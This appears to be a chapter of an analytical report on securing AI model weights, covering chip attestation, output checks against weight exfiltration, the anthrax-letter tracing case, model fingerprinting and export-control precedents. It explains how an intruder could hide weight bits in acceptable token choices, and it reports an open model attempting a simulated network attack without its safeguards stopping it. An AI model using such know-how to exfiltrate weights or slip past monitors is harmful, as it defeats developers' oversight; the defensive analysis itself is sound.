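Model weights are even easier to hide than a virus because they can be stored on a disk drive, which doesn't need a freezer. Running a large model is harder to hide because it takes a cluster of advanced chips, so inspectors could try to check the chips instead of looking for the file.

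One method is hardware attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to sign a statement of what it is running. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads, which can include the model. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign both the number and the fingerprint. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. Confidential computing also begins with attestation.

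Attestation can be strong evidence only about the chip that responds, and only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key. An inspector with a complete list of advanced chips and a response from each could conclude that none was running an unapproved model at the time. But chips missing from the list would raise the same problem as the vials in the cold room. Attestation also would not reveal a copy that nobody is running, because storing a file does not require an AI chip.

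### Checking a model's answers

It may be more practical to stop new hidden copies from getting out. An intruder who controls the servers that run a public model could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit how much of the weights could leak this way.

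A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, question and seed should get almost the same answer. In the proposed system, a gateway records every question, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server with a trusted copy of the model then checks a random sample of the answers. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing one, because the server can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token.

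The match is not perfect even when nobody has interfered. Computers round off their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order depends on how busy the chips are. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently through rounding alone. The checking server estimates how likely each difference is to come from rounding and flags those that are too unlikely.

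An intruder who wants to avoid detection can use only the choices that the check would accept. If it would accept m different tokens at some point in an answer, the choice between them can carry at most

log₂ m

bits of hidden information. When only one token is acceptable, that is zero. Without any check, a free choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens could carry about 17 bits. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the average falls to 0.02 bits a token, or roughly a thousandth as much.

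Rinberg and colleagues measured a somewhat smaller reduction. They tested open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 real user prompts. For the largest model, the check cut the amount of data an undetected intruder could send to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If a public service were busy enough for a thief to get K3's weights out in four days, the same reduction could extend the theft to more than two years.

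The rate of false alarms is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 1%, but its list of results gives 0.01%. In a million checks, people would have to investigate up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Some false alarms would still be useful, because the same check finds faults in the software.

The limit holds only if nobody tampers with the checking server or the records, the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check, and the weights have no other way out. Like a cap on outgoing data, the check does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a disk, nor does it prevent distillation. The experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones and left out a technique that companies often use to speed up answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) studies the same threat using a statistical test that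 stays reliable however often someone looks at the running results.

### The anthrax letters

Neither attestation nor output checks can find a copy that has already leaked. If one turns up, investigators may still be able to work out where it came from. The most thorough attempt to trace a copied item followed the anthrax letters of 2001.

The bacteria in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. USAMRIID, an Army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, received the strain and shared it with other laboratories. Every laboratory's stock descended from the same sample, so the main genetic sequence could not distinguish one laboratory's stock from another's.

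A technician then noticed that when spores from the letters grew for longer than usual, a few of the colonies had a different colour or texture. These colonies were mutants, and scientists working for the FBI developed tests for four of the mutations. A stock that contained all four would be a possible source of the spores.

The FBI also needed stocks to compare. The government had no list of everyone who held anthrax, because the rules at the time covered only transfers. Investigators used transfer records, publications and interviews to find laboratories with the Ames strain. They demanded samples from most of the American laboratories, searched three, and asked three foreign laboratories to cooperate, two of which did. They collected 1,070 samples from 20 laboratories. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports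 that 947 of these gave a clear result for all four mutations.

| Mutations found | Samples | Samples expected if the mutations occurred independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 876 | 841 |
| One | 50 | 101 |
| Two | 11 | 4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.07 |
| Four | 8 | 0.0004 |

Seven of the eight matching samples came from USAMRIID, and the eighth came from a laboratory that had received material from it. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), records showed that all eight derived from one flask, RMR-1029. The flask held spores from more than 30 production runs, which probably explains why it contained so many mutants.

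The match greatly shortened the list of suspects. Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID researcher, had been under public suspicion since 2002. The investigators cleared him because he had never had access to the area where the flask was stored. They then focused on people with access and concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had created and maintained the flask, sent the letters. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

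### Why the match was not proof

The FBI had asked the National Research Council to review the science. The council's committee found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but could not establish this on their own. The committee did not assess the other evidence or whether Ivins was guilty.

One reason was that the collection of samples was probably incomplete, since some stocks might have been secret and others destroyed. The FBI's sampling instructions were also too loose to ensure that each sample represented its stock. An incomplete collection can show that one flask matches, but it can't rule out a match with a flask that was never sampled.

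The origin of the matching samples was also less striking than it looked. USAMRIID had supplied 63% of the 947 samples, so even if matches had been scattered at random, there was about a 14% chance that seven or more of the eight would come from there. Random scattering is also unrealistic, because many of the samples were related. The table's last column has the same weakness. The mutations clearly occurred together far more often than chance would explain, but shared ancestry could account for that, so the pattern does not by itself show which related stock the spores in the letters came from.

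The tests could miss mutations that were present. When a contractor diluted material from RMR-1029 more than tenfold, the tests usually missed the mutations. Each laboratory sent its samples in duplicate, but the FBI's contractors tested only one of each pair. The statistical analysis also left out 112 samples with an unclear result, and four of those had tested positive for the other three mutations.

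The committee thought that some of the same mutations could have arisen separately in another stock. In a large culture, mutants that are poor at forming spores keep growing after other cells have stopped, so similar mutants may appear repeatedly. The FBI had not investigated this possibility properly. Steven Salzberg, a geneticist who worked on the sequencing, disagreed with the committee and told Live Science that the chance of a coincidence was "vanishingly small" (*Anthrax in 2001 Letters Was Traced to Maryland by Genetic Mutations*). Nobody had done the experiments that would settle the question.

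Even a perfect match would not have shown who sent the letters, because the spores in them did not come straight from the flask. Someone would have had to grow more from a sample of it. Alice Gast, who chaired the committee, called the science "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", Arab News reported. The FBI replied that science rarely solves a case alone. That is fair here, since investigators used genetics to narrow the search and then relied largely on records of who had used the laboratory.

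### Fingerprints for models

A developer can use similar methods to check whether a suspect model is a copy of its own. It can look in the suspect model for a secret marker that it put in its own model before anyone could steal it, or for features that its model already had.

A typical marker is an unusual question with a prearranged answer. The developer trains or edits the model to give that answer, then puts the question to a suspect model. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same answer. The marker has to survive fine-tuning, which is further training that a new owner might do. *FPEdit* (2025) added markers by changing a small part of each model, then fine-tuned each one on 45,000 to 156,000 examples. Nearly all the markers survived. The developer should deposit the secret question with someone independent beforehand. Otherwise the accused company can say that the developer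 went looking afterwards for a question that its model happened to answer the right way.

Investigators can compare a suspected copy's weights or behaviour with the original's even if nobody added a marker or otherwise prepared for a theft. *SELF* (2025), which proposes a way to compare weights, says earlier weight comparisons often failed when someone had altered the weights, or wrongly matched unrelated models.

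*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a behavioural test that uses prompts to push the original model to prefer one of two words, then checks whether a suspect model has the same preferences. If an unrelated model agreed half the time by chance, the probability that it would agree on at least 90 prompts out of 100 would be about 1 in 65 million billion. The real probability is higher because models trained on similar text share some preferences, much as the anthrax stocks shared an ancestor, so the test needs trials on real models. The paper tested 463 models with further training and 230 compressed ones, all derived from five known originals, and reports very few false matches.

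Error rates in other work are higher. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared models' answers to identify which models were derived from others. In tests involving more than 600 models, the method missed 10 to 20% of the derived models, and 5 to 10% of the matches it reported were wrong.

Those figures would be worse in a search for unknown copies. Hugging Face hosts about two million models, so a test that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated models would produce about 20,000 false matches there, far more than the likely number of real copies of any one model. *Stemma* (2026) holds the false-match rate at 1%, because a wrong accusation can have serious legal consequences, and reports how many derived models each method finds at that rate. A fingerprint match is much more convincing when there is already another reason to suspect that particular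 model.

### The model that could read bamboo slips

In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that could answer questions about images. They said it had cost less than $500 to train. Users soon noticed that its structure and code nearly matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University.

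The Chinese developers' evidence came partly from ancient bamboo slips that belong to Tsinghua. They had trained their model to read the characters on the slips, using images they had scanned and labelled themselves and never published. Llama 3-V could read the characters too, and made the same mistakes. The two models' weights were also very similar. The Stanford students apologised in June, and the team took the model down.

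The bamboo slips worked as a hidden marker, although the developers had not intended this. The shared mistakes were especially good evidence because two teams can both learn to read a character correctly but have no reason to misread it in the same way. It also helped that Llama 3-V's weights were public, so anyone could examine them.

### Copying is easier to prove than distillation

Because training starts from random numbers, two developers who use the same design and data will still end up with different weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned copy stays numerically close to the original.

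That makes a close match hard to explain innocently. If two sets of n weights are unrelated, the correlation between them will typically differ from zero by about

1 / √n

For a million weights, chance normally produces a correlation of about 0.001. A correlation of 0.1 would be a hundred times larger, and a lightly fine-tuned copy usually has a correlation close to 1 with the original. Models with similar designs can share some broad patterns, which can cause false matches, so comparing individual weights is safer than comparing averages.

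A distilled model has its own weights, so this comparison finds nothing. Only its behaviour resembles the original's, and that can have other causes. The two developers may have used much of the same training data. The Internet also contains a lot of text written by popular models, so a new model can pick up another's phrases, or even claim to be that model, without its developer intending to imitate it. The best evidence of distillation is often in the original developer's own records, such as the payment details and synchronised requests that Anthropic used to identify who was distilling its models.

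Investigators can't always get a suspected copy to compare with the original. If a thief offers a stolen model only as a hosted service, the owner can test its answers but not its weights. If a government uses the model only inside its own agencies, the owner can't test anything.

### Whom tracing deters

A fingerprint identifies the model but not the person who leaked it. A developer that gives its weights to several customers can mark each customer's file differently. Ten markers, each either present or absent, can distinguish up to 1,024 customers. The marks would show which customer's copy leaked, though not which employee was responsible. If the thief took the developer's own unmarked copy, investigators would have to rely on records of who had used it, as they did with the flask.

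Tracing deters people only if they can be punished. Suppose investigators find half of all leaked copies, trace 80% of those to a person and punish the person in 90% of those cases. Someone considering a leak then faces a 36% chance of punishment, which would worry most employees. A foreign intelligence officer who never leaves their own country faces almost no chance of punishment, and better fingerprinting of copies would not change that. Nobody stood trial for the Soviet smallpox weapon, even after Yeltsin's admission.

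Tracing is also slow and can harm the wrong person. The anthrax investigation took more than 600,000 hours over about seven years. In 2008 the US government agreed to pay Hatfill, who had been wrongly suspected, $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit over how officials had treated him. A company with known customers or a registered laboratory with good records can expect to trace a leak faster, because there are fewer places to look.

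Once weights are public, a fingerprint hardly narrows the search. If police find an open-weight model on a fraudster's computer, they can probably tell who trained it, but thousands of other people will have downloaded the same file.

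## Do the encryption controls predict what will happen to model weights?

Muffett thinks the encryption controls do predict what will happen to model weights. RAND expects protecting weights to become more important as models improve, but he expects it to become less important. His precedents are the Unix source code, encryption, and copied music and films, which all spread despite efforts to stop them. A June 2026 TechCrunch article added spyware to the list.

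The argument holds even if some secrets never leak, because outsiders can build their own versions. They rebuilt Unix and wrote their own encryption programs, and after that, guarding the originals hardly mattered. Muffett thinks the same thing is happening with AI, but faster. Less than two years after Meta's LLaMA leaked, he writes, people were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers for fun. He considers RAND's advice sensible for something like a company's HR database, but he thinks AI developers who count on regulation to protect their lead will lose to competitors who share their work and keep improving it.

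That argument is mainly about business. When a free model catches up with a paid one, customers gain at the seller's expense. But if the model can also break into a hospital's computers, its free release is the harm that controls are meant to prevent, and it matters whether the release comes in one year or three.

The spyware precedent is weaker than the others. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added "intrusion software" in 2013. The US Commerce Department then withdrew its proposed rule because the vague definitions also covered legitimate security testing. The withdrawal shows how hard such controls are to draft, but because the rule never took effect, it doesn't show that spyware would have spread despite it.

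The prediction also depends on the choice of precedent. The number of known holders of smallpox virus fell from 75 to two in about eight years, so someone who started from that case would expect controls on model weights to work.

### Controls that bought time

Some people judge export controls more favourably. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although the controls leaked throughout their 45 years. Soviet agents smuggled in mainframes, and in the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped make its submarines quieter.

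CoCom's leaks did less damage because the Soviet Union used its smuggled computers badly. A truck factory, military plants and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM machine, whereas each could have had its own copy of a stolen model. CoCom is therefore a better precedent for controlling chips than for controlling weights. Galeev and Sastry also expect less from CoCom-style controls today, because American alliances are looser and China can retaliate.

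The encryption rules also delayed the spread of strong encryption, because they restricted the companies whose products most people used. A rule on a few AI companies could similarly delay the spread of model weights, but it would do less to stop the few people who want a model for an attack and will make some effort to get one.

Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* takes a middle position, arguing that export controls can delay a rival but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Its evidence is mostly about adoption. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The article acknowledges that downloads are not the same as products or revenue. But the history of encryption controls fits its view, since American companies made most of the world's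 popular software both before and after the government relaxed the rules.

### Six differences between encryption and model weights

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Leading models in 2026 | Effect on the prospects for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first copy | One programmer's time | Billions of dollars | Much better |
| File size | Fits on a floppy disk | More than a terabyte | Slightly better |
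| Equipment to run it | Any personal computer | A cluster of advanced chips | Better for about a year |
| Useful life of a copy | Decades | Short in competition, longer for misuse | Short delays are worth more |
| Who can build an equivalent | Developers in at least 35 countries | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Better only if governments cooperate |
| Result of wide use | Mostly protects people | Protects people and arms attackers | None, but failure is more harmful |

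The largest difference between encryption software and model weights is the cost of the first copy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nobody could build a leading model single-handedly, as Zimmermann built PGP. But catching up costs much less than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch labels its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even a large error would leave Kimi K2.5 much cheaper to train. High costs prevent amateurs and most countries from building such models, but they don't stop a well-funded company that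 is a few months behind.

File size matters less. Cody writes that people can transmit a trained model in seconds. That is about right for the smallest LLaMA model, but Kimi K3 takes hours to transmit on a fast connection and would fill about a million floppy disks. A large file helps a developer detect or slow a theft, but its size stops mattering once the weights are public.

The need for chips is a better reason to expect a different outcome, at least for a company or government that wants to serve millions of users. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which belongs to SpaceX. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. As small models improve, criminals can also do more tasks without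 advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

How long a copy stays useful depends on what the holder wants it for. A sound 128-bit cipher from the early 1990s still can't be broken by trying every key, so a person who got one copy never needed another. A company with a two-year-old AI model is badly behind its competitors, so delaying a commercial or military rival by even a few months is valuable, though delaying a fraudster is less so.

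Few developers can build capable models, so governments could in principle negotiate with all of them, which was impossible with encryption programmers. Without an agreement, one developer can supply everyone by releasing its weights. Even if the United States guarded every American model perfectly against theft, Moonshot could still publish its next one. The possibility of such a release is the strongest reason to expect weights to spread as encryption software did.

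The last difference affects how much control is worth attempting. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that wide use of encryption mostly protected people. Open models also protect people. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But attackers can use the same models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network. It completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

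### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is a rough guide to how long good security can keep an equivalent from being available to everyone.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

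Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, puts the gap at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a later open model. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the leading American models across five fields.

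Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. The figure for private questions could be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly. The study also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, while AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking.

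These estimates can't be used to predict when open models will match today's best closed ones, because they look back from an open release and progress comes in jumps. The closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. In the joint test, Kimi K3 did not get full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20 on average. Zvi (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that K3 was six months behind and adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one. The companies may also have had stronger models in private, which would make the delay between a capability's first appearance and its public release longer than any of these figures.

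Export controls do not explain the whole gap. American companies spend far more on computing and would probably lead anyway, although the delays reported at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that the controls widen that lead.

### What six or twelve months are worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open equivalent. That time is more valuable because AI keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of √13, or about 3.6, every six months, so a security review that costs $1 million today would cost about $277,000 in six months and $77,000 in a year.

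A defender does not have to wait for the lower price. Suppose a software company spends $1 million a year, at a steady rate, on checks that cost $1,000 each at first. If the cost falls r-fold a year, the number of checks it can make in a delay of t years is

1,000 × (rᵗ − 1) / ln r

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, so the table includes those rates too.

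| Yearly fall in cost | Checks in six months | Checks in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,000 |
| 5-fold | 770 | 2,490 |
| 10-fold | 940 | 3,910 |
| 13-fold | 1,020 | 4,680 |

At the 13-fold rate, doubling the delay gives the defender 4.6 times as many checks, because checks are cheapest in the last months. But the rate isn't constant. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A faster early fall would make the first few months of delay more valuable, though some of that fall may just be companies dropping the premium they charge for a new ability.

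Attackers also benefit from falling costs. According to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. If costs fell 13-fold over a year, each attack would then cost about $77. A delay therefore achieves little if defenders don't use it.

They may also be unable to use all of it. If each repair needs $1,000 of AI and $1,000 of staff time, a year's fall in AI prices cuts the total by less than half, from $2,000 to $1,077. Installing the repairs also takes time. A critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In biology, where defences such as vaccines take longer still, even twelve months might not be enough.

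### What control costs American companies

The sales that American companies lost to the encryption rules are hard to add up. The clearest example is still Brokat, which was chosen by critics of the rules. Usage figures for AI models are much more detailed, but they do not show how much business companies have lost to export controls.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion of these, or 53%. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) reports that the three American models handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese.

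These figures leave out requests sent directly to a developer, models that companies run themselves, and consumer apps such as chatbots, so they don't measure shares of the world market. 刘 also notes that American models still lead clearly in spending. In coding, for example, customers spent 22% of their money on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 10% on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that American controls may have sped up China's rise by forcing its companies to build cheap, open models. They point out that the gap narrowed during three years of chip restrictions. That is evidence that the restrictions did not stop China from catching up, but Chinese companies might have caught up sooner with more chips.

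The order against Anthropic came on 12 June, so it cannot have started the shift to Chinese models on OpenRouter. Those models had led for 30 weeks in a row by the week ending 22 November, which means their run began around the start of May. Price is a more likely cause. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far. American companies also keep most of their best weights private for commercial reasons, and no change in export law would alter those reasons.

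The order may have done more damage to trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run on its own machines. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Leading models can't be trained overnight, so the order didn't create these companies' products, but it did give them a selling point. Foreign encryption companies had a similar selling point in the 1990s. Anthropic's models were available again within three weeks, but a foreign business that relies on one now has to allow for the chance of another order.
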